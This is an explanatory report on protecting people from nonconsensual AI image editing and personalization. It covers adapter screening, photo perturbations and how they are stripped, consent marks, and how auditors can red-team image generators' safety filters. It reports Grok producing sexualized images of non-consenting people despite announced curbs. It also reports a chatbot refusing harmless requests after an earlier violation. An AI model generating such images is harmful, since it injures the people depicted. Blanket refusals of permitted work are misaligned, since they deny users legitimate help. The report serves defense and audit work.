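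The other way is to read the weights without generating anything. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 60,000 adapted models, each trained on a different person, and found consistent directions in the weights that correspond to features such as a beard. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict attributes of an adapter's training images from its two matrices, B and A.

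A practical difficulty is that different matrices can describe the same adapter. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so the adapter produces the same images even though the matrices differ. Putterman and colleagues designed networks that give the same output for all pairs related in this way.

These results show that the weights contain information about who is depicted, but the researchers largely made their own adapters under controlled conditions. A host would have to screen files from thousands of uploaders who use different base models and training settings, and the method is not yet shown to be reliable for that. Reading the weights is most useful where running the adapter might create an illegal image. In other cases, a few generated pictures are easier to interpret and to explain to an uploader who appeals.

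Neither check shows whether the person agreed, so the host still needs a consent recording.

Screening files one at a time also misses harmful combinations. Civitai's 218,000 adapters could form almost 24 billion pairs, far too many to test. A host that wants to keep sexual adapters from running with adapters of real people should therefore label each file during screening.

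## Anti-DreamBooth: altering photos so that models cannot learn a face

Every check described so far depends on a company that runs a model or hosts a file. A man who downloads a base model and trains an adapter at home, using photos from a woman's social media page, can avoid all those companies. The photos may be the only thing she controlled. So since 2023, researchers have looked for ways to alter photos before people post them, so that a generator can't learn or edit the face.

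These alterations, called protective perturbations, are small changes to a photo's pixels that people barely notice but that disrupt a neural network. Security researchers have studied such changes for over a decade as a way to attack image recognition. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the protective version as the same attack with the roles reversed, because the photo's owner wants the model to fail. They say the owner's main handicap is that she can't change the photo after she posts it, while anyone who copies it can process it however they like.

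### Making training fail

The best-known early method is *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023). It targets DreamBooth, which trains a model's weights on a few photos of one subject. This is difficult because the model it must disrupt doesn't exist until the abuser trains it on the altered photos.

This gives the problem two levels. At the inner level, the abuser trains a model to reproduce the altered photos as well as possible. At the outer level, the defender chooses the alterations so that the resulting model does badly on the person's real appearance:

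choose δ to maximize E(θ*(x + δ), x), with no change in δ larger than η

Here x is the original photos and δ is the changes to them. Training on the altered photos produces the weights θ*(x + δ), and E is the error of a model with those weights on the originals. The limit η keeps the changes hard to see.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every possible δ, so Le and colleagues approximate the solution with a stand-in model. They train the stand-in briefly, alter the photos in the direction that most increases its error, train it on the altered photos, and repeat the cycle 50 times. The process took five minutes on a data-center chip. At the default limit, the reported image quality implies that a typical color value changed by about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

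Le and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from each of two face datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They protected four photos of each person, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated 30 pictures per prompt. They measured the face detection failure rate, which is the share of pictures in which software found no face. For the other pictures, they measured identity similarity, which is the cosine similarity between the generated face and the person's real photos. Good protection raises the failure rate and lowers the similarity.

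On VGGFace2, the failure rate rose from 7% to 63%, and similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect on CelebA-HQ was much weaker. The failure rate rose from 10% to 31%, so about seven in ten pictures still contained a face, and similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

Forty people also judged sets of six pictures based on the VGGFace2 photos. On average, they thought 3.70 of the six showed the right person when the photos were unprotected, and 1.16 when they were protected. That is a large reduction, but a harasser may need only one picture that looks like the victim, and at this rate would still get about 19 by generating 100.

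The protection also worked against textual inversion and LoRA adapters, and against a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one used to compute it. It was less reliable when some of the photos were unprotected or when the photos were compressed, as these results for VGGFace2 show.

| Photos used for training | No face found | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Four unprotected | 7% | 0.63 |
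| Four protected | 63% | 0.33 |
| Three protected, one clean | 50% | 0.43 |
| Two protected, two clean | 29% | 0.53 |
| One protected, three clean | 8% | 0.61 |
| Four protected, then moderately compressed | 19% | 0.49 |
| Four protected, then strongly compressed | 8% | 0.59 |

Moderate compression removed more than half of Anti-DreamBooth's effect on similarity, and social networks routinely compress uploaded photos. Le and colleagues still considered the method reasonably robust to compression because the generated pictures had poor image quality. That is too generous, since a blurry picture can still do plenty of harm if the face is recognizable. On the project's website, they acknowledge that their tests "do not represent all potential attacks".

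### PhotoGuard and editing

A month earlier, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) had introduced PhotoGuard, which protects a photo against editing instead of training. This is easier in one respect, because editing a photo does not change the model.

The simpler of PhotoGuard's two versions targets the encoder, the part of the model that compresses a photo before editing, and makes it encode the photo as something like a plain gray image. The stronger version targets the whole editing process and pushes the finished picture toward gray. In one example, a user asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The simpler protection caused visible flaws but the men still appeared in wedding suits, while the stronger one kept the model from adding the suits.

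Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of unprotected ones, using a structural similarity score on which 1 means identical. The average was 0.75 when they added only random noise, 0.58 with the simpler protection and 0.50 with the stronger one. PhotoGuard therefore changed the results, but the scores don't measure whether the results were harmless. In the wedding example, the user had told the model to leave the men's heads alone, so their real faces remained in the spoiled picture. An intimate image with the same flaws could still humiliate the person in it.

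### How much protection survives

Later tests found weaknesses in both methods. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight protections, including PhotoGuard and two versions of Anti-DreamBooth, on photos of 50 people. None was best overall, and stronger protection generally meant more visible changes to the photos. The results also varied a lot from person to person, mainly because training is sensitive to the particular set of photos. Someone therefore can't predict from the average results how well a protection will work on her own photos.

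Deliberate removal of the protection is a bigger problem. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anti-DreamBooth and three successors, and none remained effective. For one person from VGGFace2, Anti-DreamBooth had reduced identity similarity from 0.69 to 0.40. After removal, similarity rose to between 0.55 and 0.66, and every generated picture contained a detectable face. Those figures cover one person and one prompt, but a second person's photos showed the same pattern with one of the successors. Some removal methods needed no machine learning skills, and one of the more advanced methods took under ten seconds per photo.

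*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) likewise calls existing protections "largely ineffective" when someone tries to remove them before training, and proposes a more resistant one. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its protection withstands compression, resizing and blur. In *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), personalization failed unless the removal was very strong. *Location Matters* (2026) reports a failure rate of 89% and a similarity of only 0.09 on VGGFace2, far better than Anti-DreamBooth's original results.

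These are real improvements, but the main model in *Location Matters* is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which came out in 2022. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) notes that photos protected against one model often lose their protection against models with a different design. Zhang and colleagues found that most protections had been tested only against opponents who adapted little or not at all, and that there was little evidence from outside the laboratory.

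Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *MIRAGE*. They submitted protected photos to the commercial editors GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. PhotoGuard and similar methods, computed using a current downloadable model, largely failed, and the editors still produced good pictures.

MIRAGE, the researchers' own method, alters a photo so that the service's safety filter wrongly classifies it as prohibited content and refuses to edit it, rather than trying to confuse the generator. All three services refused more than 88% of the protected images. Compression and resizing made no difference. Among ordinary kinds of handling, cropping photos as a social network might gave the lowest refusal rate, 72%. Informed attempts to remove the protection cut refusals by Gemini and Grok to 12.5%, or 6 photos out of 48, but also damaged the photos enough that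 an AI judge no longer recognized the people in the edited versions. The method does little against a model on someone's own computer, which can run without a safety filter.

A company can also undo this protection without meaning to. Nasery and colleagues' success against Grok fluctuated within a few weeks in June 2026, apparently because of unannounced changes to the service. If a company makes its filter more accurate, the filter may stop flagging these photos.

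MIRAGE has another drawback, because it works best when the filter misclassifies the photo as sexually explicit. The woman in the photo would then be unable to edit her own portrait, and her attempts might count against her account. A parent who protected a child's photo this way could face worse consequences if a service classified the upload as an abuse image. Nobody should recommend the method for children's photos until the services have ruled this out.

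### Who should do the protecting

Even a perfect perturbation would protect only the photos it was applied to. A person can replace the photos on her own page with perturbed versions, but not the copies that others have already saved or the photos that friends, employers and schools post of her. In the tests by Le and colleagues, one clean photo among four weakened the protection without destroying it, but an abuser could discard the protected photos and use only the clean one, which is enough for reference-image editing.

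The burden also falls on the wrong people. A student would have to process every photo she posts for years because a classmate might someday misuse one, and she would have to keep up with the research to know whether her method still worked. If she trusted it too much, she might post pictures she would otherwise have kept private. Chen and colleagues warn of this "false sense of security".

The researchers behind these defenses accept much of this. The PhotoGuard team wrote that it did not mean to suggest that "individual users should safeguard their own images by themselves", according to APH Networks' *MIT's ‘PhotoGuard’ Prevents AI From Editing Your Images*. Salman hoped that social networks would protect photos when people upload them (PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI*, 2023). Le and colleagues argue that clean photos would no longer be a problem if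 all social media used their system, with lawmakers' support.

Protecting photos at upload is much better than leaving protection to individuals. It would cover photos that friends post, and a platform could add the perturbation after its own compression, so the compression wouldn't damage it. The platform could also update its stored copies when a better method appears, which would partly overcome the disadvantage that Zhang and colleagues describe.

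The computing power required was once a serious obstacle. If Anti-DreamBooth takes five minutes to alter four photos, a platform that received 100 million photos a day would need about 87,000 data-center chips running continuously. Newer methods avoid this by training a network once and then using it to alter any photo. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes one such method, whose alterations are also designed to survive mild attempts to remove them.

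Protecting photos at upload doesn't stop someone from deliberately removing the protection, and it would slightly degrade everyone's photos. A platform that adopted it should tell users that it makes casual abuse harder, not that their photos are safe.

### A mark that the generator's maker honors

Perturbations are fragile partly because they have to work against a model whose maker isn't cooperating. If the maker cooperates, a mark that its system can recognize is enough. In 2023, Salman and colleagues proposed that developers cooperate by giving users and platforms a tool for protecting photos, and by training later models to respond to the same alterations so that old photos stay protected.

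*GuardDoor* (2025) develops a version of the idea in which a provider trains its model to return a black picture or noise whenever a photo contains a hidden mark, and adds the mark to photos that their owners submit. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) shows that a model can respond to an invisible watermark in this way while still editing other photos normally. Further training might remove the response from a downloaded model. A company that runs its own service doesn't need to train the model to respond to the mark, since the service can check for it at upload and refuse the request.

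No major generator appears to honor a "do not personalize" mark in photos yet. Existing signals are mostly meant to keep web content from being collected for AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that 45,837 of 3,445,751 websites (1.3%) published an opt-out from AI training, nearly all through instructions to the automated programs that collect web pages. These instructions apply to a whole site and have no effect on someone who saves one photo and uploads it to a generator. The IPTC photo metadata standard, which news agencies use for captions and credits, has had a field for prohibiting AI training since 2023. The field is stored in the photo file, but many sites strip metadata from the pictures people upload.

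A newer proposal attaches the signal to the person. In June 2026 the actress Cate Blanchett launched the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament (The Next Web, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, 2026). Anyone can verify their identity and mark the use of their likeness as permitted, conditional or not permitted (Computer Weekly, *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*). The underlying standard applies to the identity itself "wherever it appears" (the law firm Venable, *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment*, 2026), so it doesn't matter who took the photo. The nonprofit behind the registry announced that AI systems "will be able to check" it (AI Magazine), but none of the laws described earlier requires them to.

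A registry works well when a prompt names the person. When a user uploads a photo of an unnamed woman, the service would have to search for her face among everyone registered, which would bring false matches and biometric privacy problems. A mark in the photo avoids this search because the service doesn't need to know who she is, but it protects only the marked copies. Generators should therefore check names against the registry and check photos for the mark.

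The mark would be useful even if a determined abuser could remove it. It would stop people who don't bother to remove it, and a service that ignored it could no longer claim that it had no reason to doubt the user's ticked box. The woman could still edit her own marked photos after a liveness check. Services should draw no conclusion from a missing mark, since most people will never have heard of the system, and treating unmarked photos as free to use would leave those people worse off than before.

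The service would also need to limit what a mark can block. For example, a councillor's staff could otherwise block cartoons of her by marking her official portrait, so the exception for cartoons of office-holders should apply to marked photos too.

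## How compliance could be tested

A company can promise to honor a mark in a photo, check consent or refuse to undress anyone in an image, but outsiders can verify this only by sending requests or reading its records. Most published tests cover one kind of request, such as undressing someone (AI Forensics) or faking election material (the Brennan Center). A regulator or independent tester would need a broader audit that also measures how often a service refuses people who have permission.

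### People, routes and requests

The audit could combine five kinds of depicted person with three routes and four kinds of request. The routes are having the service train an adapter, running an existing adapter, and editing a photo. An ordinary request might change the background, a humiliating one might show the person drunk under a desk, a deceptive one might show them taking a bribe, and an intimate one would show them nude.

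The auditor has to decide the right response to each combination before the test starts, or the company can dispute every result afterward. The table gives one possible set of responses for photo editing.

| Person depicted | Ordinary | Humiliating | Deceptive | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, after a liveness check | Make it | Make it | Make it, with a label | Refuse, unless the service specializes in verified consent |
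| Another adult who has agreed to this use | Make it | Make it | Make it, with a label | Refuse, with the same exception |
| Another adult who has not agreed | Make it only if body, clothing and actions stay the same | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| An office-holder who has not agreed | Make it | Make it only as a cartoon about their public role | Refuse | Refuse |
| A child | Make it if a parent agrees | Do not test | Do not test | Never test |

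This gives 60 combinations across the three routes, or 51 if the tests involving children use only ordinary requests. The other requests are left out for children because even a humiliating request that isn't sexual could lead a faulty generator to return a sexual picture of a child.

When a user asks a service to train a model on an adult's likeness, the service should refuse unless that adult has agreed, even if the user wants only a portrait. To test how hosts screen existing adapters, the auditor should upload some with false or empty descriptions. Hosts still rely heavily on what uploaders write, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026).

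The most useful comparison keeps the photo and prompt the same and changes only the consent. A volunteer passes a liveness check and requests an image of herself in an invented scene, a friend makes the same request with her recorded consent, and a third person makes it after the volunteer has refused. If all three get the image, the service has no working consent check.

Testing a service only with alarming prompts would not show whether it checks the photo. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), Gemini and GPT systems blocked 87% and 82% of edits with harmful wording, but only 24% and 22% of neutrally worded edits to harmful pictures, such as violent ones. The study did not test consent, but it suggests that a service can block most harmful wording while doing little to check the photo.

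### Volunteers and invented adults

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid et al., 2026) tests whether photo protections prevent nudification, using 648 AI-generated pictures of clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. It avoids real photos because the procedure could harm the person depicted even with informed consent. Auditors testing intimate requests should also use AI-generated people, and choose faces that are clearly well over 18.

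Test results for invented faces could differ from those for real people. Invented people can't record consent, pass a liveness check or withdraw permission, and no model will recognize them as politicians. A service may also be more lenient if it detects that a portrait is AI-generated, as some systems were in Ren's test.

Volunteers can fill part of this gap. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in which nine reporters used fully clothed photos of themselves. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. Because the reporters had agreed to the test, they could tell Grok clearly that the person pictured did not consent without creating a real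 victim.

They did not ask for nudity, and an auditor shouldn't ask volunteers to accept it either, so tests with volunteers can't show what happens when someone requests a nude of a real person. Volunteers may also differ from typical targets in age, dress or the number of photos they have online. To partly fill the first gap, the auditor can run the other three kinds of request with both volunteers and invented adults. If the refusal rates are similar, the results of intimate requests for invented adults are more likely to apply to real ones. For the office-holder row, the auditor could recruit local councillors who agree to the specific scenes.

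### Measuring both kinds of error

The harmful completion rate is the share of prohibited requests for which the user receives a harmful picture. Its counterpart is the wrongful refusal rate.

Qiwei and colleagues judge whether an intimate picture is harmful by measuring whether it is sexualized, looks natural and shows a recognizable person. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. In one of their comparisons, PhotoGuard cut average face similarity from 0.60 to 0.10, but the nudity score rose from 1.02 to 1.34 out of 2. A tester who measured only face similarity would have judged the protection a success. They also found almost no correlation between nudity and pixel-by-pixel measures of how much a protection changed the picture, so these commonly used measures can't replace measuring nudity directly.

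*FVH-Bench* (2026) tests for deceptive pictures by having graders assess the whole image, including any visible label, as an ordinary viewer who hasn't seen the prompt would. This is a sensible way to judge what the service delivered. But users can crop out the label, so an auditor should also grade a copy without it.

The auditor should also distinguish refusals from other failures to produce the requested image. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates written refusals from errors and empty responses. Of the 24 Reuters requests that did not produce a sexualized image, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. Others produced a generic error, no response or a picture of someone else. The auditor should retry after an error, because the cause may be a server fault rather than a safeguard.

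*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two refusal rates in a formula that separates strictness from the ability to tell requests apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

An auditor can measure how well a service tells harmful requests from harmless ones with the score z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests it refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A service that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. One that refuses 99% and 60% is stricter but scores only 2.33 − 0.25 = 2.08. A regulator might still prefer the second service for intimate images, because it misses one harmful request in 100 instead of ten. The auditor should therefore publish both rates as well as the score.

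The auditor should also report results by sex, skin tone and dress, including head coverings. Small samples can hide differences between groups. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared refusals by race using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference is to arise by chance. The differences were not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small. An auditor needs about 430 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 10% and 5%, and about 2,300 per group for rates of 2% and 1%.

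An image editor can complete a request, such as adding a new background, and still treat people unequally by making other changes they did not agree to. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that image editors lightened the skin in 72% to 75% of edits of Indian and Black portraits, compared with 44% of edits of White portraits.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a service produces no harmful pictures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence.

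Showing that a generator produces harmful images for fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. A true rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 harmful images per million harmful requests.

Testing each of the 51 combinations 300 times would take 15,300 trials. The auditor could run 3,000 trials for each of the three most serious combinations, which are requests on each route for intimate images of an adult who hasn't agreed. That would bring the total to 23,400.

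These figures assume independent trials, but if 30 people each appear in 100 requests, results for the same person will tend to be similar. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the 3,000 trials count as only about 500 independent ones, which supports a rate below 0.6%. Adding people therefore helps more than adding requests per person.

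A prompt's wording and chance variation also affect test results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) generated 3,200 images from four equivalent prompts because a model's outputs vary too much for a single prompt or a small sample to show how it behaves.

Each trial also needs a new conversation. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chatbot refused 116 of 120 image requests in conversations that contained an earlier violation, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 requests in conversations without one. Reusing conversations would therefore make a service look safer and more restrictive than it is. A separate test should send repeated requests from one account to see whether account monitoring catches them.

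### Testing the camera check

*Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) is the international standard for testing liveness checks. It defines separate error rates for the liveness check and for the whole system, which also compares faces.

| Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | The share of attacks of one type that the liveness check accepts as genuine |
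| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | The share of genuine attempts that the liveness check treats as attacks |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | The share of impostor attacks of one type that the whole system accepts |
| RIAPAR (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) | IAPAR plus the share of genuine users whom the system rejects |

An attack type is a way of making the fake, such as printing a photo or molding a mask. ISO uses an example of two systems to show why testers should rate each type separately. One system stops every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other stops 85% of attacks of every type. The first has a better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth type can beat it every time. The auditor should therefore report the result for the worst type. With 100 attempts per type,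 even a perfect result shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3%.

IAPAR matters most for consent because the service must confirm both that a live person is present and that they are the person in the photos. A liveness check can't stop a live accomplice, so the audit should also have willing strangers and, for a harder test, the volunteers' siblings try to pass as the volunteers.

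The ISO standard covers attacks in front of the camera but not software that feeds a synthetic video directly into the app, which the auditor has to test separately. ISO also warns that results from different laboratories may not be comparable, since they depend on the testers' skill and materials. A certificate reporting zero errors shows only that the attacks one team tried did not succeed.

### False claims, withdrawn consent and repairs

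To measure how often a service accepts false consent claims and proceeds, volunteers can submit each other's photos with a false attestation, a recording of the wrong person or a permission that covers a different use. If the service only requires a ticked box, close to 100% of false claims would probably succeed, but publishing the rate would make that weakness hard to ignore.

An auditor can test revocation by having volunteers agree to adapters and later withdraw permission. The auditor records how long the service takes to start refusing new pictures, delete each adapter and remove existing images, and reports the slowest cases along with the median.

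Tests should apply the same measurement to reports from people depicted, through every available channel, because a platform's response can depend on the channel used. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of X in which reports of nonconsensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast removals. The audit predates the 48-hour removal laws, so it can't show whether X complies now.

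After a company announces a fix, the auditor should repeat the test. Reuters ran a second batch about two weeks after the first, and Grok produced sexualized images in 29 of 43 cases (67%), down from 82% in the first. With samples this small, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of three. The auditor should also keep half of the requests secret, so that the company can't pass by blocking only the ones it has seen.

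### Legal limits and substitute tests

Testers may not try to generate child sexual abuse material without explicit legal authority. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States and several other jurisdictions, an attempt is unlawful whatever its purpose or result.

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that US federal law had no protection for testers. Arkansas had an exception, but it did not protect them from federal charges. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants a narrow federal one. To keep offenders from posing as testers, the federal safe harbor could cover only a company's employees and contractors. That limit is sensible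 for company testing, but an independent auditor would also need protection, through appointment by a regulator.

Britain has gone further by legislating for a new defense for testers, but nobody can rely on it until ministers write the regulations. A minister told the House of Lords that testers face "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)), and BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* named technology companies and child safety charities as the defense's intended users. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers charge testers fees, suspend their authorization and make it a crime to break its conditions. In the EU, recital 13 allows for compliance testing where national law provides a defense.

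Until a tester has such authority, only indirect tests are available. Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, suggests checking separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults, because a model that can do both can probably combine them. This test can reveal a risk but can't show that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her team had removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

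Suriyakumar and colleagues test an adapter by attaching it to a model, feeding in random noise and recording the model's internal activity, without producing a picture. A classifier then compares the average activity with that of adapters whose training material is known. The researchers trained 2,000 adapters for controlled tests, half on adult pornography and half on ordinary pictures. They also tested adapters from public sites and, through authorized organizations, adapters made to generate child abuse images. The method reliably detected both the pornography and the child abuse adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to recover what an adapter depicts from its weights, without running the model.

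Both methods are promising ways to screen files, but Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim to detect harm that arises only when users combine adapters. Outsiders also can't use either method on a hosted chatbot whose weights the company keeps private. For those services, an auditor can check whether the service recognizes ordinary pictures of invented children and applies stricter rules to them. An authorized body would have to carry out the remaining tests.

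A test with adults could still produce a sexual picture of someone who looks like a child. Before testing, the team should agree with lawyers and the relevant authorities on how to stop the test and report such a picture without copying it.

### Access, data and welfare

A tester can break a company's rules just by testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit inputs meant to produce undesirable outputs, and that violating these policies also violates the terms of service. The company could then suspend the tester's accounts partway through the audit.

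An auditor needs written permission to test, or legal power if it is a regulator. It should send most requests from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify, since the company could apply stricter filters to known test accounts. For requests for intimate images of real politicians, the company could offer a mode that runs its checks and records the decision without making a picture. This would test the filters on prompts and photos, but not the check on the finished image.

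The audit should collect as little personal data as possible. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of cosmetic surgery previews, sent only synthetic faces to commercial editors and left no images stored with the intermediary it used. An audit with volunteers has to use real faces, so the company should agree not to train on the volunteers' photos and to delete them afterward. The auditor should encrypt the results, delete harmful pictures after any appeal, and keep every test adapter under its control.

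Volunteers should agree separately to each kind of scene, choose whether to see the results and be free to withdraw without losing their pay. The Reuters reporters used photos of one another, but an auditor should recruit outside its own staff, because employees may find it hard to refuse. Graders need protection too. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that some review tools blur images to reduce harm to moderators. Software should sort the pictures first, so that graders see only those it can't classify reliably and a sample for checking its accuracy.

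### Evidence of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Since the EU standard sets no permitted failure rate, comparing a generator with its competitors can help show what was achievable. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests that three rival chatbots declined, so xAI could hardly argue that nobody knew how to prevent the results. Matching competitors isn't always enough, though, because a whole industry can be careless.

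A regulator could limit the expected number of harmful images instead of setting one failure rate for everyone. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a year would produce ten harmful images, while one that receives a million would produce 1,000. The larger service should have to achieve a lower rate, and it can usually better afford to. Companies should also have to show that they wrongly refuse few requests, act quickly on reports, and keep failures from recurring after they fix them.

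Existing benchmarks provide some evidence of compliance. *BODYBENCH* tests photo protections, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* tests editing filters, and *FVH-Bench* helps grade deceptive pictures. None of them appears to test whether a service checks for consent, and no official scheme for testing this seems to be operating as of early December 2026.

Any single test also goes out of date when a company changes its model or filters, but continuous monitoring can show whether problems persist. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined roughly 50,000 in which it had generated an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualized images of real people made on request, but human annotation reduced the estimate to about 1,500, or 3% of those examined. The images appeared throughout the period, weeks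 after X announced its restrictions. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

Such monitoring can't show whether a particular person agreed to the use of their likeness. It also misses private conversations and pictures that disappear before researchers can retrieve them. Images from 1,436 conversations were unavailable, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, so the worst cases could be missing.

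| Method | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off test | Both error rates under controlled conditions | Becomes outdated after a change to the service |
| Continuous monitoring | New kinds of abuse and whether a fix lasts | Sees only public activity and can't establish consent |
| Disclosed logs | Total requests, repeated attempts and response times | The company decides what to record and how to classify it |

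Of the three methods, only logs can show how many harmful requests a private service receives, which a regulator needs to know to estimate the number of images. Companies can disclose totals by type of request and outcome without handing over users' photos. The auditor can check those records against its own undisclosed tests, because it knows when it sent each request, what it asked for and what came back. If a company recorded 300 of the auditor's requests for intimate images as ordinary edits, its totals would be unreliable.
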